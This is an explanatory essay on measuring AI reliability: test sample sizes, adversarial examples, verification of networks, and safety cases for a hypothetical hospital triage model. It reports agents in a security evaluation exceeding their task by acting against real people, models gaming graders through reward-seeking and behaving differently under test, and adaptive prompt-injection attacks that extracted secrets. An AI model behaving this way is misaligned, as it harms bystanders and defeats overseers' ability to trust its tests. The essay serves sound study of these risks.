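Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model will do the same thing twice. Suppose two models each succeed on 80% of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task. The first model scores 1 and the second 0.36. A hospital could avoid using the first model for the tasks it fails, but it would have to check all of the second model's work.

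Researchers tested 15 models released over two years on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of stated confidence, had improved much less than accuracy. Newer models may do better, but developers would have to measure reliability separately from accuracy to know.

### The rule of three

For the gravest failures, such as sending a patient with a heart attack home, the hospital hopes to count zero. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

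(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The table applies it to a service that answers a billion queries a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day the tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
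| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the real number of failures a day may well be zero, but the tests are too few to distinguish zero from 300,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails once in 10,000 queries has a 36.8% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. Kaur examined eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 questions, and concluded that they are adequate for harms that occur about once in a hundred queries but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

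Asking each question only once also hides risk, because a language model picks its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help with 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave harmful help at least once with 74% of them.

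Nobody can afford 10,000 answers to every question, so Angell and colleagues used white-box access to make an altered version of the model that misbehaves often. They then corrected for the alteration:

estimate = average of *h* × (probability of the answer under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered one)

Here *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the original's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 answers. An ordinary sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

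In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to predict risks in large deployments. They measured each query's chance of producing a harmful output, fitted a curve to the ten riskiest and extended it. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method works only if the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

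Counting is harder still for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start an agent ten times just before each milestone, and it fails every time. They want to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1%. These results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts at a milestone if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only up to 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

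### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. They often quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test could show about software held to such a standard. For an observer with no other information, they found that the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

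*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. To get an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, engineers would have to test it for a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If engineers ran 10,000 copies side by side, they would still wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

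People can trust a bridge without testing it for a thousand centuries because its builders can apply a heavier load than it will ever carry, and a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 10. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of a heavier load, because a tiny change in the input can change the output completely. They also considered a developer's good record as evidence. If a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier products, an observer who started with no opinion should put its chance of succeeding on the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, far below the confidence an airliner needs.

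Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, since the most frequent faults show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Language models come closer to this exception than flight computers do. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and three billion test queries are only three days' traffic for the service in the table. Judging whether each answer was acceptable is harder. If a judge, human or automatic, overlooks one bad answer in ten, a correction could still give a useful bound, but not if the judge overlooks nearly all of the rarest and subtlest failures. The hospital can't speed up its testing as much, because each triage test needs a realistic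 patient and a verdict from experienced nurses.

All these calculations assume that test inputs are a fair sample of the inputs in use, so that the failure rate is the same in both. The assumption fails when conditions change, as when a new virus makes last year's patients unrepresentative, and it fails more badly when an adversary chooses the inputs. A model that fails only on one phrase that appears in one query in a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests, but anyone who knows the phrase can make it fail every time. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, passing every test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The assumption would also be false for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

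### Natural shift and deliberate attack

These two ways of breaking the assumption need separate definitions of robustness. Robustness to natural shift means maintaining performance when cases change without anyone trying to cause a failure. Testers can measure it by dividing accuracy under the new conditions by accuracy under the old. If the triage model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% when the hospital starts using a different form, the ratio is 0.9.

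Robustness to attack means keeping up performance when someone picks the worst change available for each case. If *x* is an input and δ is any change from an allowed set, the error rate under attack is

average over cases of [ the largest error(*x* + δ) over all allowed δ ]

where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Imagine that every patient could describe the problem in 20 ways and that the model misreads exactly one of them for each patient. It is right 95% of the time when patients choose their words at random, and never when an attacker chooses the words.

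Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request, without trying to get around the model's safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark questions were about three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. This is a reason to doubt that results on these benchmarks apply to ordinary use, though the questions may resemble real attacks more closely.

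### Adversarial examples and the cost of resisting them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. The network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

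They explained this with a simple weighted sum. If a model adds up *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … over all the numbers in a picture, and an attacker moves each number by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the total rises by

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

A small colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 0.007, the total rises by about 10, although no single number has changed noticeably. A large network is more complicated, but it is built from such sums.

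The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Networks trained this way usually did worse on ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of this loss could be unavoidable. In their mathematical example, one strong clue is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues are each slightly better than chance. A model that averages the weak clues can be more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting each clue slightly. They proved that any model with 99% ordinary accuracy in this setting has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A model that used only the strong clue would be 95% accurate with or without an attack.

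The proof is sound, but real pictures may not resemble the example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between pictures of different classes in several standard datasets. The classes were more than twice as far apart as the attacks under study could move a picture, so a model could in principle be both accurate and robust on those pictures. They attributed the loss of accuracy in robust models to training methods, but it has been hard to remove. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack on a dataset of small pictures where the best ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the test, since some attacks change a picture so much that people no longer see the original object either.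 The conflict that NIST mentions between accuracy and robustness therefore exists for current methods, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for real images.

### How defences of language models have fared

People attack language models mainly with text. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. Developers have often tested their defences by replaying a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead tested 12 well-known defences against human and automated attackers that adapted to each one. The attackers fully or substantially broke all 12.

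*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups by an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, revealed all the secrets that the testers had planted, the first two within ten rounds. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

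The rule of three, which would put that filter's failure rate below 1 in 5,000, does not apply here because each attack built on earlier ones. Kaur recommends counting a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial. The filter's task was also fairly easy if the secrets were specified in advance. Recognising dangerous medical advice would require judgements that simple code can't make.

A failed attack campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign breaks unsafe models much more often than acceptable ones. Suppose it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. A model would have to answer about 4,400 questions from a fixed list without failing to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models failed once in 1,000 questions and acceptable ones once in 2,000. But if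 the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. To learn these rates, testers must try the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build unsafe models for comparison but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

### What testing does establish

Testing gives more certain answers to narrower questions. To compare two versions of the triage model, the hospital can run both on the same patients and look only at the cases where exactly one is right. Suppose the new version is right on 40 of these and the old one on 15. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Detecting a change in the rate of a rare harm takes far larger samples. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700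 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Tests are also good at finding failures of a known type. A single reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, however high its average score. The developer can keep the case and rerun it on every later version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the developer should rerun the other tests too.

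The hospital can estimate the error rate for a fixed population, such as last year's patients, by testing a random sample, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. It can keep the estimate current by checking a random sample of new patients every month. It would need a proof to be sure about every input in some range, including the ones an attacker would look for.

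## Can the requirements be proved instead of tested?

Researchers can prove that a small network has some narrow property for every input in a stated set. With large language models, the calculations become too long, and many of the properties people care about have no exact definition.

### What a proof about a network says

A proof first requires a specification, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The claim to prove is that every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. A program called a verifier then proves the claim, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

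Suppose a triage system contains a tiny network that receives *x*, the patient's temperature minus 37°C. It has two neurons:

*a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*)

The output *y* = *a* + *b* is the distance from normal temperature, and an alarm sounds if *y* is above 1.5. The hospital wants a guarantee that the alarm won't sound for any temperature between 36 and 38, so the specification is that *y* ≤ 1.5 whenever −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1.

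Verifiers often use bound propagation, which sends a whole range of inputs through the network at once. In the simplest version, the verifier calculates that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same *x*. *a* reaches 1 only at 38 degrees and *b* only at 36, so they can't both be 1 for the same temperature.

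Better verifiers keep *x* in their bounds. Over this range, *a* never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and *b* never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1

The *x* cancels, and the verifier has proved that the alarm stays silent.

In larger networks the lines leave some slack, which builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. In this network it could treat temperatures below 37, where *a* is 0, separately from temperatures above 37, where *b* is 0. But 50 neurons that could each be on or off give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, so a good verifier has to rule out large groups of cases at once.

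### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still described the verification of neural networks as an open problem. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting into cases, won in both 2025 and 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on four kinds of network.

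| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Correct class throughout a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when one or more pixels change | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every colour value may change by 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

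The transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models, were harder to verify than an image classifier about 1,800 times their size. Attention multiplies activations by one another, and straight lines approximate products poorly. The comparison is a little unfair because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easiest problems, though they had also made the transformers shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed.

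The sentence classifiers look closest to what a hospital needs, because one of them handles medical questions. A language model first turns each question into 30 numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters then classifies those numbers. The proofs cover only the small network, so if the language model turned "crushing pain in my chest" into the wrong 30 numbers, the patient would get the wrong answer even though the proof was valid.

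*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) went further and certified the next-token choice of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Its certificates for the whole model depend on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of two, so they are weaker than a strict proof. They also cover only tiny changes to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. By the researchers' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so certificates for changes this small do not cover changing even one word.

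Developers can make proofs easier by training networks with verification in mind, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network, which correctly classified 57% of unaltered pictures from a standard set of small pictures. The best ordinary networks get nearly all of them right. α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% of the pictures would still be classified correctly if an attacker changed every colour value by up to 8/255. For changes of up to 2/255, a similar network classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 66% were proven to stay correct.

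Verifiers are software too, and they have bugs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark is poorly suited to catching false ones, and the judges rejected ten of ACT's answers on other problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself.

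### Guarantees from random noise

Bound propagation requires white-box access. Randomized smoothing needs only black-box access and works with networks of any size, but it gives a guarantee about a modified classifier. To classify a picture, the modified classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing that answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability *p*, the safe radius is

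*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the picture by a distance *r* shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. The attacker does best when the boundary between the classes is flat and they move the picture straight towards it. The probability of the original answer then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75 at worst. The probability can't fall to one half, where another answer could win, until the picture has moved 0.64.

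Users estimate *p* from a sample because its exact value is unknown. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then by the rule of three, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out, although the only uncertainty comes from sampling the noise.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test pictures. This radius is a limit on the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a picture's colour values. An attacker who shifts each of a photograph's roughly 150,000 colour values by one brightness step out of 255 moves it a distance of about 1.5, which is outside that radius. According to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and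 Certification* (2022), the standard method certifies only round regions of this kind.

Text presents a further problem because a small change to a sentence can change the right answer. "I have chest pain" and "I have no chest pain" differ by one word, but a triage model should treat them differently. A useful guarantee would cover every sentence with the same meaning as the input, and nobody has defined that set exactly.

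### Why verification is hard in general

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks built from neurons like *a* and *b* above is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that quickly settled every verification problem would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A single neuron can represent that clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

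max(0, 1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

Each clause gets a neuron whose activation is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network that adds up these activations outputs 0 only when every clause is true, though it needs some extra neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1. Proving that its output is never 0 is therefore the same as proving that the clauses have no solution. Ladner and colleagues used 100 networks built on this principle to catch faulty verifiers, because the right answers were known in advance. α,β-CROWN solved all 100, which had up to 100 variables each. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are much easier.

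For decades, many computer scientists also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result of Katz and colleagues still stands because it does not depend on the hypothesis. Whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) also remains open, and is known as the P versus NP question. But any minimum running times for verification that researchers derived from the hypothesis are no longer supported. The refutation does not automatically provide a fast verifier, since translating a network into 3-SAT can produce a much larger problem.

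Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that no efficient examiner can detect certain kinds of planted flaws, under the cryptographic assumption that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. This assumption is compatible with the refutation, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow to use, but it would fail if P equals NP. If the assumption holds, no fast verifier can reliably pass clean networks and reject those with such flaws, because doing so would detect the flaws.

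### Shorter proofs through understanding

These hardness results apply to methods that must work for every network. For a particular network, knowing how it works can make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 very small transformers. Each had to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time.

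Testing every possible input amounts to a proof here, and it is feasible because there are only 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. The same approach does not work for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens.

The researchers worked out how the transformers find the largest number. The attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one less than it, so the largest usually gets most of the weight, and the model then copies the number with the most weight. The researchers used this to design 102 proof strategies. One strategy checks the models only on sequences with at most three different numbers, which is enough to cover the rest. For example, if a model is right about (50, 20, 20, 7), (50, 31, 31, 7) and a few similar sequences, it must also be right about (50, 20, 31, 7).

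| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computing than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee is lower than the real accuracy because the proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Even if a part of the network hardly matters according to the explanation, the proof must allow for the most damage a part of that size could do. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that matched the explanation more closely.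 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations as well as models.

Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when errors can combine. Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices in the attention calculation, each with only a small error. When they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out. Their transformers had only one layer, whereas errors in a language model could build up over dozens.

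The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, has since turned to a weaker goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims to estimate a network's behavior more accurately than random testing could with the same effort. ARC's example is a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random trials to see it once. If they know the conditions are independent, they can estimate each condition's probability from about three million trials and multiply the results.

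Treating the three conditions as independent saves an enormous amount of work, but the estimate can be far too low if they aren't. If the same unusual input triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule that out. ARC hopes that estimates can be good enough without proof, and plans to train a model until the model's estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. The work is at an early stage. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, white-box methods beat simple sampling, but the team then moved to simpler networks with random parameters to develop the theory.

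### Who writes the specification?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for using proofs. The plan combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, with a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

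The main objection is that nobody can write the specification of "harm". A hospital that wanted to prove its triage model never harms a patient by making them wait too long would need a formula for "too long" that covers every illness. It would also have to decide how to weigh one patient's delay against another's. It could use a stand-in, such as death within 24 hours, but then the proof would not cover a patient who survives with brain damage. Similarly, if the world model assumes that a nurse reads every rating within five minutes, the proof would not cover a night when the department is short of staff and nurses take longer.

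Supporters can reply that a partial specification is still useful. The hospital can state exactly that no patient with a recorded blood oxygen level below 85% should get level four or five. A proof that the system follows this rule would prevent one kind of disaster, though it would not show that the system is safe. The objection is therefore strongest against attempts to prove that a general-purpose assistant is harmless, and much weaker against proofs for a system with a narrow job. Even for a narrow job, the hospital needs a network small enough to verify, or another component that enforces the rule.

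### Proofs about code

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could complete the proofs. Such work used to be very slow. For example, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

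Claude wrote the proofs here, but they are about code. Programmers divide code into functions with definite jobs, so a proof can deal with one function at a time. "No memory errors" also has an exact meaning that hardly changes between libraries. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, an earlier project on translating between two proof languages, describes a general method for generating specifications. People define the method once and then apply it to many tasks, which the company reports made verification 350 times faster than doing it by hand.

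People can rely on these proofs without understanding or trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense while searching for a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. The checker is short enough for experts to verify. People still have to read the specification, since the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong property.

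A hospital could use the same approach for part of its triage system. A language model could write the rating rules as an ordinary program, along with a proof that the program never gives level four or five to a patient whose recorded blood oxygen is below 85%. That guarantee would hold even if nobody knew how the model came up with the rules. But it would not cover mistakes by a model that turned patients' words into the program's inputs.

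## What would show that a model is safe and aligned?

Showing that a model is safe and aligned is harder than proving that a triage program never breaks a stated rule, or testing how often a model's ratings match those of senior nurses. Safety depends partly on things outside the model, and alignment depends on what the model would do in situations nobody has tried.

### Safety belongs to a use, alignment to a model

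NIST's definition of safety, which comes from the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723, covers only what a system does "under defined conditions", so anyone who calls a language model safe has to say what the model can access and who checks its work. Much of NIST's advice on safe operation is therefore about people. For example, deployers need clear information on responsible use, and someone has to document the risks found in real incidents.

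An accident at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, shows how much test conditions matter. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that testers gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. They could not have reached anyone from a sealed network. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations and resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

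Alignment concerns whether the model pursues what people intend. Saying that a model pursues something is a way of predicting what it will do in new situations, and need not imply that it has feelings. If the triage model pursues ratings that nurses rarely dispute, it will probably match a tired nurse's rating even when that rating is too low.

An aligned model can still be dangerous. Suppose the triage model aims to put the sickest patients first, but its training data predate a new disease whose early symptoms look like a cold. It will send patients with that disease to the back of the queue. A misaligned model can also be harmless. A model that flatters whoever scores it does little damage if it only sorts old appointment letters into folders. If the hospital moved that model to triage, it would become dangerous without any change to its parameters.

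### Whose intentions?

Whether a model is aligned depends on whose interests it is meant to serve. A patient in the waiting room wants to be seen soon, so a triage model that served only its current user would rate everyone level one, the most urgent. The hospital wants a fair queue, the developer may want few complaints, and the public wants a model that doesn't discriminate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the broadest standard and calls goals misaligned if they conflict with human interests.

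In a 2020 paper on alignment, Iason Gabriel adds that even a single person's wishes can mean several things, including their literal instructions, the intention behind them, and what would be good for that person. Since people also disagree about values, Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral views could all accept. Developers have taken the more practical approach of ranking competing instructions. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for instance, place company policy above users' requests. Testing a model against such a ranking can show that it follows its developer, but not whether the developer's policy is good.

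### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The hospital might start by claiming that the triage system will cause no more avoidable deaths than nurses working alone. It would divide that claim into smaller ones, about error rates or what happens when the model goes offline, and attach evidence to each so that a reviewer could challenge them individually.

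For the most capable models, the argument that a model is safe usually takes one of three forms: the model is unable to do the harm, safeguards would stop it, or it would not try. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set these out in 2024, along with a fourth for the future, in which trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the system. A developer can combine these arguments, but two are much better than one only if they are unlikely to fail together. For example, a model that can break into company networks may also be able to disable the program that monitors it, in which case the first two arguments would both fail.

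### The model is unable to do the harm

The easiest safety claim to support used to be that a model is unable to cause harm, because then its goals don't matter. For hacking, that claim has quickly become harder to support. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these newer OpenAI models did on every completed run.

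Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Zero Energy network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the network to hold for much longer. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

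The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to predict that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. They are weaker reasons to claim that the model is unable to carry out such an attack, because that claim has to hold even if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards.

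Developers can still argue that a model is safe because it cannot do harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". But success in the next category, "Hard", rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. A safety case based on failure at the Elite level might therefore need replacing when the next model is released.

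### Safeguards would stop it

Safeguards include training a model to refuse, monitoring its conversations and limiting what it can access. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but 8.5% of attempts still get through. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰), and attackers who learn from their failures usually do better. The safety case therefore also needs evidence about the other layers of defense, such as how quickly monitoring would catch an account that keeps trying. A hospital can make a stronger safety case for a narrow tool. If ordinary code lets the triage model return only a number from one to five and a sentence, the model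 can't attack a network whatever its goals, though it can still return the wrong number.

### Why good behaviour leaves the goal open

As models become more capable and people give them more access, the case for their safety depends more on the claim that they would not try to cause harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on behavioural tests that include more than 54,000 simulated tasks. Such tests can expose a model that exceeds its authority, but they are much worse at distinguishing a model that shares its developer's goal from one whose goal is to score well.

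Suppose that developers train two triage models by scoring their ratings against those of senior nurses. Model A pursues the right order of patients, and model B pursues a high score. Whenever the nurses are right, both models give the same rating and receive the same score, so training has no reason to change either. A tester who wonders which of the two is in use can update the odds after each pass:

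odds of A after the test = odds of A before × (chance that A passes ÷ chance that B passes)

If both are equally likely to pass, the fraction is 1 and passing more tests does not change the odds. More tests help only if B sometimes misjudges what the grader wants. If B failed once in 10,000 tasks for that reason and A never failed, 54,000 passes in a row would multiply the odds of A by about 220. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, say that current models seem to make such mistakes, but that further training usually reduces them.

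Simpler systems have had the same problem. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. They also mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. In both cases, researchers could find the mistake by separating two things that had always occurred together, such as by moving the coin. It is harder to separate a developer's wishes from a grader's approval, because any test that somebody scores has a grader.

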